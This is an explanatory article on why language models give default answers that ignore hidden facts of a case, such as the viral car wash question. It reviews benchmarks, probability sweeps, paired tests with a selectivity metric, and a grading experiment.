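# Can Language Models Reason from the Facts of a Case? Evidence from Failures in Reasoning, Advice and Design

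## Two ways a model can reach an answer

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give the answer that usually fits a type of question even when a fact of the case makes it wrong. The best-known example spread across social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. All four assistants in the original post recommended walking, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Walking is good advice for most errands at that distance, but here the car has to get to the car wash too.

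The facts of the case are what is true of the particular situation, whether stated in the question (the distance) or only implied (the car has to come along). "Walk" is the default answer, which usually fits questions of this kind and which a model gives when nothing overrides it. The short distance is a cue, a prominent feature that pushes a model towards the default answer. That the car must be at the car wash is a hidden constraint, an unstated requirement that rules out the default answer.

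Models that get such questions wrong can still be very capable. By December 2026, the leading models have proved famous open conjectures. John Pavlus's Quanta Magazine article *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions a general-purpose OpenAI model that in May solved a well-known research problem in a single attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, calls this uneven performance "jagged", meaning that models get excellent results on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks.

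### From text to answer

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. A model's training distribution is the range of texts and tasks it has been trained on and how often each kind occurs. Advice on short trips presumably mostly recommends walking, and a model that has learned this pattern will predict such texts well. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), reports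 that several researchers attribute the weak suppression of default responses to the next-token training objective, which favours completing statistical patterns over deliberate reasoning. This is a plausible explanation of why models tend towards the default answer, but predicting text can also require more than knowing what is common, as with the next line of a correct proof. The explanation therefore doesn't account for the many occasions when a model avoids the default answer.

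Post-training comes next, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it depends on a check of correctness, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation gives the right result. Such checks are easy to create in mathematics and programming, but few exist for everyday advice, and a fluent recommendation to walk may well please a rater who is reading quickly. This difference is one possible explanation for why models that can handle a research problem still overlook the car.

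The prompt is the text a user types. A company that offers an assistant usually places a system prompt before it, which gives standing instructions on matters such as tone or forbidden topics. The model processes both as one text, so the same model can answer the same question differently in two products.

The software also normally draws each token at random according to the computed probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. If z is the model's score for a token and T is the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose the odds of "walk" over "drive" are 3 to 1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.7 the odds rise to about 4.8 to 1, and at 0.2 to 243 to 1. Someone who asks once at 0.7 still has roughly a one-in-six chance of getting "drive", so one reply is weak evidence of what the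 model usually answers. For this reason, Li and colleagues asked each model every question in their main benchmark seven times, with an empty system prompt and a temperature of 0.7 where the provider allowed it.

A model can also write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. This affects the answer because everything already written is part of the input for the next token. A line such as "the car has to get there too" changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Developers train some models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube", then justifies the choice by claiming that a white cube looks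 dark once it is in coffee. A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the lines of the riddle and chooses the beans. Longer reasoning does not guarantee a correct answer, because a chain of thought can be irrelevant or repetitive, or can elaborate a default answer at length.

### Fetching a familiar problem or building the one at hand

Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways of solving a problem. A solver working "top-down" finds the "closest-match template problem" in a huge stock of stored problems, fills in a few details from the new case, and answers the template. A solver working "bottom-up" builds a detailed model of the actual problem from its own facts. Ruthenis holds that language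 models work top-down and that people can work bottom-up.

In the car wash example, a model using the top-down route treats the problem as the familiar question of whether a short trip is worth driving. Given a distance of 50 metres, it answers "walk" and offers stock reasons about fuel and convenience. A model using the bottom-up route starts from the facts that the person and the car are both at home, and that the car must be at the car wash to be washed. Walking would leave the car at home, so the person has to drive, however short the distance.

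Ruthenis compares the top-down method to filling an irregular outline with ready-made paper shapes, and the bottom-up method to colouring it in with a pencil. With enough shapes, the collage can match the outline as closely as needed, and Ruthenis accepts that a rich enough stock of templates would be as reliable as human problem-solving. But the stock might have to be impractically large, and Ruthenis thought progress by this method might level off at about the capability of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That guess has not held up. Either the collage method scales better than Ruthenis expected, or newer models do something besides collage, and hard mathematical results alone are not enough to tell which. Sotala first gave about a 70% chance that reasoning models left the overall picture unchanged, then lowered it to at most 30% after a discussion with readers.

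We cannot tell from one correct answer how a model reached it. Li and colleagues point out that a model may answer "drive" because it recognizes that the car must be at the car wash, or because it treats driving as the safe choice in any walk-or-drive question. The two models' answers differ only when the car isn't needed there. If the person is going to buy a gift card, the first model switches to "walk", while the second still recommends driving. A well-known question may also have been in the training data along with its answer. Sotala expected a similar problem with his own test cases. Developers might fix them as soon as they read about them, and later success would then not be evidence that models were nearing general intelligence. Song and colleagues allow for this difficulty by counting as reasoning failures both plain errors and performance that looks adequate but fails under minor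 variations.

The distinction is also a matter of degree. Ruthenis acknowledges that people often start with a stored template and then adjust it until it fits the problem. They sometimes skip the adjustment. Sotala recalls thinking, during a power cut, that he would play a video game until the electricity came back. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 10,000 people answered the car wash question with the same two options, and only 71.5% chose "drive".

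Templates can also be very abstract. A model that applied the template "Check that everything the task needs will be in the place where the task happens" would answer the car wash question correctly, and a similar one about a tyre shop, for what anyone would call the right reason. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) found that language models can recover the sense of text in which nonsense strings replace most or all of the content words, turning "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". Matching patterns of that kind is very different from looking up a stored sentence. The label "pattern matching" is therefore not enough to judge a model by, and it is more useful to find out how closely the model's answers follow changes in the facts.

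### Which unstated facts matter

Building a model of the case requires deciding what belongs in it, a difficulty much older than language models. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, pioneers of AI based on formal logic, described what they called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, one for the colour an object has after painting and one for the position it has after moving. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden, it does not follow logically that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. Someone has to add a statement that moving an object does not change its colour, and M actions and N properties require almost M × N such statements. Logicians have more or less solved this technical version, using rules by which a property persists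 unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Philosophers took up the wider question, still open, of how a reasoner picks out the unstated facts that matter without going through all those that don't. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard should update its record of where the spoon in the cup is, but it can ignore the room temperature. Which facts matter also depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare.

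*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a study of how prompts affect models' answers to the car wash question, presents the question as a modern instance of the frame problem. The question doesn't say where the car is, but people immediately infer that it is at home. The decisive step is recognizing that walking to the car wash leaves the car where it was, which is the kind of fact about what an action doesn't change that troubled McCarthy and Hayes.

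Language models do not represent the world as a list of logical sentences, so the technical problem does not arise for them in its old form. Their training shapes which facts influence an answer, which works well when the relevant facts are the ones that usually matter. The car wash question is probably hard because the car's location is irrelevant in most questions about whether to walk or drive. People miss relevant facts too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of novice chess players, who overlook consequences they could work out from the information they have. But as the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected, pointing to human limits does not explain how any reasoner, human or machine, decides what to consider.

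### Three causes of a wrong default answer

A model can give a wrong default answer because it lacks knowledge. For example, a model that does not know who may certify a document could send someone to a cheap copy shop that has no authority to do it. Better training data or a reference text would help in that case. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the car wash error, because the model only needs to know that a car must be at the car wash to be cleaned.

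A model may instead have the knowledge and not use it, meaning that it can state the knowledge when asked directly but does not apply it while solving a task. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote everyday requests with an impossible premise hidden among numbers, and selected replies that showed some awareness of the problem but complied anyway. They then asked four models again, either pointing out the problem or asking about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. In both conditions, more than 90% of these replies became correct refusals for every model. This is strong evidence for the selected replies, but because they all showed some awareness to begin with, the test does not show how much knowledge the models had when their replies never mentioned the problem.

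Alternatively, the model may use the knowledge but give it too little weight. Once the car has to be at the car wash, the distance should no longer matter. If the model treats this requirement as only one consideration among several, "drive" becomes more likely, but a short enough distance can still lead it to answer "walk". Li and colleagues found this pattern in all seven models whose exact probabilities they measured. The requirement shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount, and the preference still varied with distance much as before.

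Different tests distinguish these causes. Asking the model about the fact directly shows whether it knows the fact. Asking the original question with and without the requirement shows whether the requirement affects the answer, and if so, whether it affects it enough. A reminder may help a model use knowledge it already has, but it cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. If the model gives the requirement the wrong weight, a reminder that makes it more cautious in general could correct the answer about washing the car but make the one about the gift card wrong.

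## The car wash question: how a short distance outweighs an unstated requirement

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted *I want to wash my car*, with four images of assistants' answers and an invitation to review them. Four days later Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many language models, published a test of 53 models on the same question. Opper used no system prompt and required each model to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason.

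On a single try, 42 models chose walking and 11 chose driving. Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five models chose driving every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Thirty-three never did, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The remaining fifteen gave both answers. General ability doesn't predict these results well, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite chose driving every time despite being a small and fairly old model.

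Most of the wrong answers relied on the same few reasons, that the distance is short and that walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the right answer, noting that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash anyway, but then chose walking. Some of the right answers also ignored the need to have the car at the wash. On its first try, Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, that producing food to replace them takes energy, and that driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. In the ten repeats it made the same argument but concluded "walk" every time.

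Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs than the 10,000 people in Opper's comparison, 71.5% of whom chose driving. But the human and model figures measure different things. Each person answered once, so 71.5% is the share of people who got the question right, while GPT-5's seven out of ten means that one model answered the same question correctly in seven runs and incorrectly in three. With only ten runs, even a model that chose at random would get seven or more right about one time in six.

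### Is it a fair question?

Many people online blamed the question instead of the models. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The complaint has a reasonable basis. People seldom ask questions with obvious answers, so a cooperative listener looks for a less obvious reading. Perhaps the car is already at the car wash, or the person only wants to buy shampoo there. Walking would then be fine. Some of the 28.5% of people who chose walking may have read the question that way, while others probably saw "50 meters" and answered without thinking further.

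Most of the reasons the models give don't fit this defence. If the car were already at the car wash, there would normally be no car at home to drive, and no fuel to save by walking. A few replies fit, such as Claude Opus 4.5's advice to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through. But telling a model where the car is does not reliably help. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 70% of trials even when the prompt included the car's location and parking status.

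Other questions of this type leave less room for a charitable reading. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) includes a question about whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Nobody needs to return a car that is already at the agency, yet models also do badly on questions of this kind. For CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, Li and colleagues required at least four of five human raters to agree on the best action. One scenario is about whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on one's car. On average, the ten models they tested recommended driving only 46% of the time.

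The same check also gives the critics some support. One candidate scenario, about a car wash five minutes from the person's apartment, failed even after a rewrite, and Li and colleagues dropped it. Each scenario had to work both with and without the requirement, so the failure does not show that raters disagreed about how to get a dirty car to a car wash. Still, the famous car wash question is probably not the best example of its kind, and the related questions are stronger evidence of a general weakness.

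### Changing the distance

The answer to one question does not reveal how much the distance contributed to it. Li and colleagues measured this in seven open-weight models, meaning models whose developers publish the weights, so that anyone can run them and read off exact probabilities. They placed the marker "Final:" where the model's answer would begin and computed how probable "walk" and "drive" were as the next word. Their decision score is

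s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score means the model leans towards walking, and a negative score means it leans towards driving. The model writes no text, so the scores vary only with the wording of the question, not with sampling. Li and colleagues therefore used six phrasings. With the car wash 100 metres away, six models preferred walking on all six phrasings, with average scores between +2.2 and +13.8. GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of two open-weight models from OpenAI, preferred driving on all six, with an average of −2.4.

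Li and colleagues then asked about the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, with a coffee shop as a control. The choice for the coffee shop should depend on distance, so the score should be positive for a short trip and negative for a long one. For the car wash, the right answer is "drive" at every distance. The car wash score would therefore stay negative if the requirement determined the model's answer, but would match the coffee shop score at each distance if the model ignored the requirement completely.

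Every model's two curves differed, and only GPT-OSS-120B's car wash curve stayed below zero at every distance. In the table, the shift is the average difference between the car wash score and the coffee score over all 14 distances. The last two columns give the first distance at which each model preferred driving.

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | Average shift | Drives to car wash from | Drives for coffee from |
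|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m | 500 m |

Each model's car wash curve has nearly the same shape as its coffee curve, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but lies 2.0 to 10.1 lower. The requirement therefore lowers each model's preference for walking, but in six of the seven models a short distance outweighs this effect. The gap between the curves varies somewhat with distance. For Qwen3-8B it is 8.8 at 10 metres, compared with an average of 4.9, but it would have had to exceed 13.8 to change the answer at that distance.

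A high correlation would not prove much by itself, because a model that understood the requirement perfectly might still become surer about driving as the distance grew, and its car wash curve would also slope downwards. The distances at which the curves cross zero are better evidence. Six models recommend walking to a nearby car wash and driving to a distant one. They switch somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, so testing them only with a car wash 5 kilometres away would not reveal the error.

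### A right answer with little to do with the car

GPT-OSS-120B looks like the exception, because it prefers driving to the car wash even at 10 metres. Its coffee score at that distance is +0.9. Raising e to the power of the score gives odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of walking, or a 71% probability of "walk" if we count only the two words. Adding the average shift of −2.5 lowers the score to −1.6, which divides the odds by about 12 and gives a 17% probability of "walk". Li and colleagues measured a score of −2.1, or 11%.

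The requirement shifts the scores of GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B by almost as much, 2.0 and 2.4 on average. But their scores for coffee are +4.6 and +6.1, so they still recommend walking to the car wash. GPT-OSS-120B gets the question right mainly because it is less likely to recommend walking in general. Its scores favour driving to get coffee at distances of 500 metres or more, a lower threshold than any other model's.

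Two further scenarios, about a petrol station and a tyre shop, gave similar pairs of curves, with correlations of at least 0.80 in every model. GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving to the petrol station at every distance. For the tyre shop, the shift was only 0.5, too small to cancel the model's weak preference for walking, so it recommended walking at 10 metres. The tyre question is a weaker test than the others because the person has a flat tyre, and driving on one is poor advice. Li and colleagues list a flat tyre as an obstacle elsewhere in their work.

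These scores show which option a model favours before it has written any reasoning, which can differ from the advice it would give a user. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to the coffee shop even at 100 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B favours driving on this measure, but it chose driving in only one of Opper's ten runs, which used different wording and required a reason. The sweeps are good evidence of how distance and the requirement combine in a model's first reaction, but they do not measure how often models give bad advice or show what happens inside them. In a follow-up paper, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) could tell from the internal states of two open models whether the requirement applied.

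The first version of the sweep paper had a more striking main result, that distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the person's goal. Li and colleagues calculated these ratios by replacing the words for the distance or the goal and measuring how far the score moved. The current version presents the ratios only as a rough ranking, because they depend heavily on the replacement. With opposites, such as "100km away" for the distance and "buy a coffee" for the goal, the ratio ranged from 4.2 to 38.2 across the seven models. With vaguer phrases it ranged from 0.5 to 18.7, and in GPT-OSS-120B the goal had about twice the effect of the distance. The replacements are hard to compare because "not far from my home" barely changes the distance, while "100km away" changes it greatly.

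A requirement that only shifts the score can still produce the right answer if the shift is large enough. In one sweep, Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper business that could not provide the needed service. In another, they varied how far someone would have to carry a large purchase home. Conflict and control curves again had related shapes, but five of six models in the first sweep and four of six in the second chose correctly at every value. So the weight models give an unstated requirement depends on the requirement, and the car wash result does not mean that it is always too low.

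### Which requirements models miss

To find out which ones cause trouble, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, which has 500 prompts from areas including shopping, travel, work and medicine. Its 142 basic scenarios each combine a cue with a hidden requirement that should override it. The cue may be a short distance, a time saving, a low price or a business whose name sounds suitable. Most of the other prompts vary these scenarios by making the cue stronger or weaker, making the requirement more explicit, or removing it.

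Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. On the 142 basic scenarios, 84.2% of their answers were correct on average, with large differences between types of requirement:

| Type of requirement | Example of an obstacle | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Scope | The petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9% |
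| Procedure | The shop has already closed | 81.7% |
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |

Presence constraints, the car wash type, are clearly the hardest, though accuracy on them varies widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1% of presence answers right, GPT-5.4 60.6% and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model in the sweeps to prefer driving to a nearby car wash, got 31.7%. It also had the lowest overall accuracy of all fourteen models on the basic scenarios, which fits the explanation that its success on the car wash question had little to do with the requirement that the car be there.

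The difficulty may arise partly because the question often names the other obstacles, or at least the object that causes them. A sofa is heavy whatever the person plans to do with it, but a car suggests no problem until one considers that walking would leave it behind. The type of cue may also contribute, because the benchmark pairs presence constraints only with short distances and time savings, never with low prices or suitable-sounding names.

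The errors are concentrated in particular scenarios. If each answer had an independent 84% chance of being right, a model would get all ten answers right on about 18% of the scenarios, but the actual figure is 69.3%. Models answer many scenarios correctly every time and get others wrong repeatedly, so a user cannot assume from an accuracy of 84% that asking again will usually correct a mistake.

Accuracy also rises as the cue gets weaker. Li and colleagues wrote versions of 19 scenarios with a strong, a medium and a weak cue, and mean accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3%. Twelve of the fourteen models improved at each step. This agrees with the sweeps, but the same caution applies. In the weak version of the car wash question, the car wash is about two miles away. Many people would drive that far anyway, so a model can answer correctly without considering where the car needs to be.

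The benchmark is better suited to showing how widespread the problem is than to comparing models precisely. Qwen3-32B, one of the tested models, graded all the answers, and its instructions included the expected answer and the requirement. Two people who regraded 300 responses agreed with it about 90% of the time on average. The versions without a requirement often differ from the originals in several other ways, which is why Li and colleagues later built the more tightly matched CORE-100.

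### Beyond cars and distances

Tang's BrainBench covers more kinds of misleading question, with 100 questions split evenly across 20 categories. In one category, the obvious tool is the one that has broken. For example, someone whose internet is down asks whether to google the solution or call the provider. Other categories involve a false premise, a stereotype that fills in an unstated detail, or an observer who could not see the object from where they stand. Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI without a system prompt.

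The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking (writing a long chain of thought before answering), got 80.3% right. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, both much older, got 39.7%. The category with the rental car, which Tang calls "implicit physical constraint", tied for hardest, with an average score of 40.0%. It also includes a question about whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking did best in this category, with 73%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got every question wrong. Questions about exponential growth, which people often get wrong, were the easiest, at 95.0%. Tang suggests that the models' training data may have included many standard examples of these, such as lily pads that double every day until they cover a pond.

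The other category at 40.0% is about what an observer can see and does not involve transport. Models therefore have trouble with some unstated physical facts even when the question does not involve a short walk. When Tang translated the questions into Chinese, average accuracy fell by only 2.6 percentage points, so English phrasing is not the main cause.

The figures for single categories are rough. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the published totals of 300 answers per model correspond to three runs. With five questions in a category, each model gave 15 answers, so a single answer changes the result by 6.7 points. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the physical constraint questions by 13.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. These changes amount to two more correct answers for GPT-5.4 and one fewer for Claude, too few to show whether thinking longer helps.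 Tang designed the questions to be trivial for people but did not test people on them. Opper's 71.5% suggests that at least the questions closest to the car wash are not trivial for everyone.

### Later models and a famous question

Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, says in the company's article that the models that fail are typically the smaller ones or those with thinking switched off. Opper's test supports this only in part. The reasoning version of Grok-4-1 chose driving in eight of ten runs, and the non-reasoning version never did. But Kimi K2 Thinking chose it in only two runs, and Sonar Reasoning Pro in none.

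Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says in the same article that the question no longer works as a test because it has spread online and models have learned it. This claim was too general. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* later polled 35 models, of which 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. In another Opper poll, *I want to wash my car*, walking got 36 of 49 votes. Her underlying concern is sound, though, and unfamiliar questions are a better test.

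Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,145 requests that no plan can satisfy, such as one that relies on a slotted spoon to carry water. A model succeeds only if it points out the problem and declines to work out a plan. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, succeeded on 54.8% of the requests, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on 45.5%. Models succeeded less often when a request contained more irrelevant numbers. Wu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote their requests and kept versions that a strong reasoning model failed, so the results should not be read as everyday failure rates. They do show that capable models released in April 2026 still had the weakness when someone searched for it.

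Results on less adversarial questions were mixed by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all of CORE-100's presence questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 answered 47% correctly. However, a model could get a perfect score on these questions by recommending driving every time. None of these studies includes a model released after July, so they do not show how the leading models of December would do.

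## Correct answers that do not depend on the facts: paired tests

A model can recommend driving to the car wash without considering that the car has to be there. Driving is the cautious choice, because someone who drives can do everything a pedestrian can and also get the car washed. A model that always chose the cautious option would therefore get full marks on a benchmark made up of such questions. We can only tell whether the answer depends on the car by also testing a version where the car isn't needed, such as the trip to buy a gift card.

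In a paired test, the model answers both versions. Over a set of pairs, let p_A be the share of answers that choose the constrained action (driving, in this example) when the constraint is active, and p_R the share that choose the same action when it is absent. The model misses the constraint at a rate of 1 − p_A. It over-applies the constraint, acting on it where it is absent, at a rate of p_R. Selectivity is the difference:

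S = p_A − p_R

A model that always switches correctly has a selectivity of 1. A model that always says "drive", one that always says "walk" and one that tosses a coin all have a selectivity of 0. Selectivity is the same quantity as Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 to summarise diagnostic tests. A medical test that comes back positive for everybody finds every sick person, but its J is 0 because it doesn't distinguish them from healthy people.

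Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions. Since accuracy is p_A with the constraint and 1 − p_R without it,

balanced accuracy = (p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

A benchmark that contains only the constrained versions reports p_A alone. Subtracting balanced accuracy from p_A gives

p_A − (1 + S) / 2 = [p_R − (1 − p_A)] / 2

So ordinary accuracy overstates paired performance by half the difference between the rate of over-application and the rate of missed constraints. For a model that always answers "drive", p_A and p_R are both 1, S is 0 and balanced accuracy is 0.5, so its perfect ordinary score is 0.5 too high. On CORE-100, the set of matched pairs that Li and colleagues built, Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18. Its selectivity was therefore 0.82 and its balanced accuracy 0.91, so its ordinary score was about 0.09 too high. If a model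 misses constraints more often than it over-applies them, ordinary accuracy understates its paired performance.

When a model answers each question consistently, selectivity is the share of pairs on which it switches correctly minus the share on which it switches the wrong way. Pairs on which it always chooses the constrained action add equally to p_A and p_R and cancel out, and pairs on which it never does add to neither. Judged by each model's most frequent answer, only one of the 1,000 combinations of model and scenario in CORE-100 was a wrong-way switch.

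### Earlier uses of small edits

Language researchers used closely matched examples well before the car wash question. *BLiMP* (2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatically acceptable. A language model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) studies a task in which a model reads a premise and decides whether a hypothesis follows from it. A model that saw only the hypotheses still got 69% of a standard test right, so many of the questions could be answered without the premise. Another model, trained on 500,000 ordinary examples that included both premise and hypothesis, scored 90.4% on ordinary questions but 54.3% on questions with revised premises.

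In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a general recommendation. Test builders should make small edits to their questions, typically ones that change the right answer, and count a model as consistent only if it gets every version of a question right. When the researchers did this for ten existing datasets, performance fell by up to 25%. They also advised against choosing edits because a particular model fails on them, since the resulting test reflects that model's quirks.

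### One hundred matched pairs

The Heuristic Override Benchmark already included versions without the requirement, but they were loose rewrites. Its car wash question mentions a road trip the next day, and the gift card version mentions a friend's birthday. The two versions of a scenario differed in length by about ten words on average, so a change in the answer could have had several causes. In CORE-100, they differ in length by at most two words, and the goal and the options stay the same. For example, one edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry.

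Li and colleagues drafted the texts with Claude, but people chose the scenarios. At least four of the five raters had to agree on the preferred action in each version, and that action had to differ between the two. No rater saw two versions of one scenario in the same round. Two auditors then compared the texts side by side, and both had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

Reaching 100 pairs took three rounds and 141 candidates. Some of the failed candidates show how uncertain everyday constraints are. One scenario depended on a jewellery shop not replacing watch batteries, but many do. Another depended on household bleach being useless for chlorinating a pool, but it can be used for that.

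Li and colleagues preregistered the study on 10 July 2026, fixing their hypotheses and analysis code in advance. This limits the scope for picking a flattering analysis afterwards. They logged five later amendments. One relaxed the standard for how natural the texts had to sound, from an average of 4 out of 5 to a minimum of 3, and another cut the number of auditors from five to two.

Each of ten models answered every version seven times. It had to choose one of two options, and a program read the choice from its response. The order of the options varied between scenarios. The last column of the table counts the pairs for which a model's most frequent answer was correct in both versions.

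| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Rank by p_A alone | Both versions right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 2= | 88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 5 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 2= | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 4 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 6 | 71 |
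| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 8 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 9 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 7 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 10 | 41 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | – | – |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so ordinary accuracy overstates every model's performance, by 0.04 to 0.11. The models' order also depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.6 is first on p_A but fourth on selectivity, while DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. I would not read much into the exact ranks near the top, because only four pairs out of 100 separate second place from fifth. The gap between that group and GPT-5.4 or Llama 4 Scout is much less likely to be due to chance.

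The models also fail in different ways. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained action in both versions of 19 pairs, and it never ignored a constraint in both versions. Llama 4 Scout chose the constrained action in both versions of 39 pairs and ignored the constraint in both versions of 19. A warning to watch for hidden requirements might help Llama with some of its errors, but Claude Opus 4.6 had no missed constraints to correct, so the same warning could only make its results worse or leave them unchanged.

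### Two errors with different costs

Over-applying a constraint often does less harm than missing it. Someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card still comes home with the card, while someone who walks to have the car washed has wasted the trip. When the constraint is in force, one of the two actions usually cannot achieve the goal, but when it isn't, both may work, and the "right" answer is the one that at least four of five raters preferred. A p_R of 0.18 therefore doesn't mean that 18% of the advice was useless.

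Balanced accuracy gives the two errors equal weight, which suits testing whether answers depend on the facts but makes it a poor guide to how much trouble a model will cause. A company choosing an assistant for customers might reasonably accept some needless caution in return for fewer impossible plans. It would still want to know about this tradeoff, since needless caution could lead customers to pay for deliveries and appointments they don't need.

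The models missed presence constraints, like that of the car wash, more often than the other four types. For presence constraints, p_A averaged 0.73 across the ten models, against 0.92 to nearly 1.00 for the other types. Over-application was about equally common for all five types, with p_R between 0.19 and 0.28, so selectivity was lower for presence constraints (0.54) than for the rest (0.72 to 0.78). This analysis was exploratory, not preregistered, and only 16 of the 100 scenarios have a presence constraint.

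The weakness behind the car wash error still appears in the stricter test. GPT-5.4 seems to be cautious about the wrong things. It chooses the constrained action in only 47% of its answers to presence questions that call for it, yet also chooses it in 31% of its answers across all the questions that don't. A general leaning towards caution cannot explain both faults.

### A judge that enforces an absent constraint

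Software can score a choice between two options, but free-form advice needs a grader, often another language model. Researchers usually tell the grader what each question is meant to test, which can lead to serious grading errors when the questions are paired.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers whose choices the software had already read, 120 from each of four versions. The four were the two versions of the pair, one that stated the constraint outright, and one that added a neutral clause of similar length. GPT-5.4 graded each answer twice, with different instructions. One set of instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response. The other also described the constraint behind the scenario, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle", even for the version in which it no longer applied.

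With the neutral instructions, GPT-5.4 agreed with the software on all 480 answers. With the description of the constraint, it agreed on all 360 answers to the versions where the constraint was active, but on only 25 of the 120 answers to the versions where the constraint was absent. Among those 120, it marked all 24 incorrect answers wrong, but also 95 of the 96 correct ones. An evaluator relying on these grades would have put the rate of over-application in the sample at 99%, when it was 20%.

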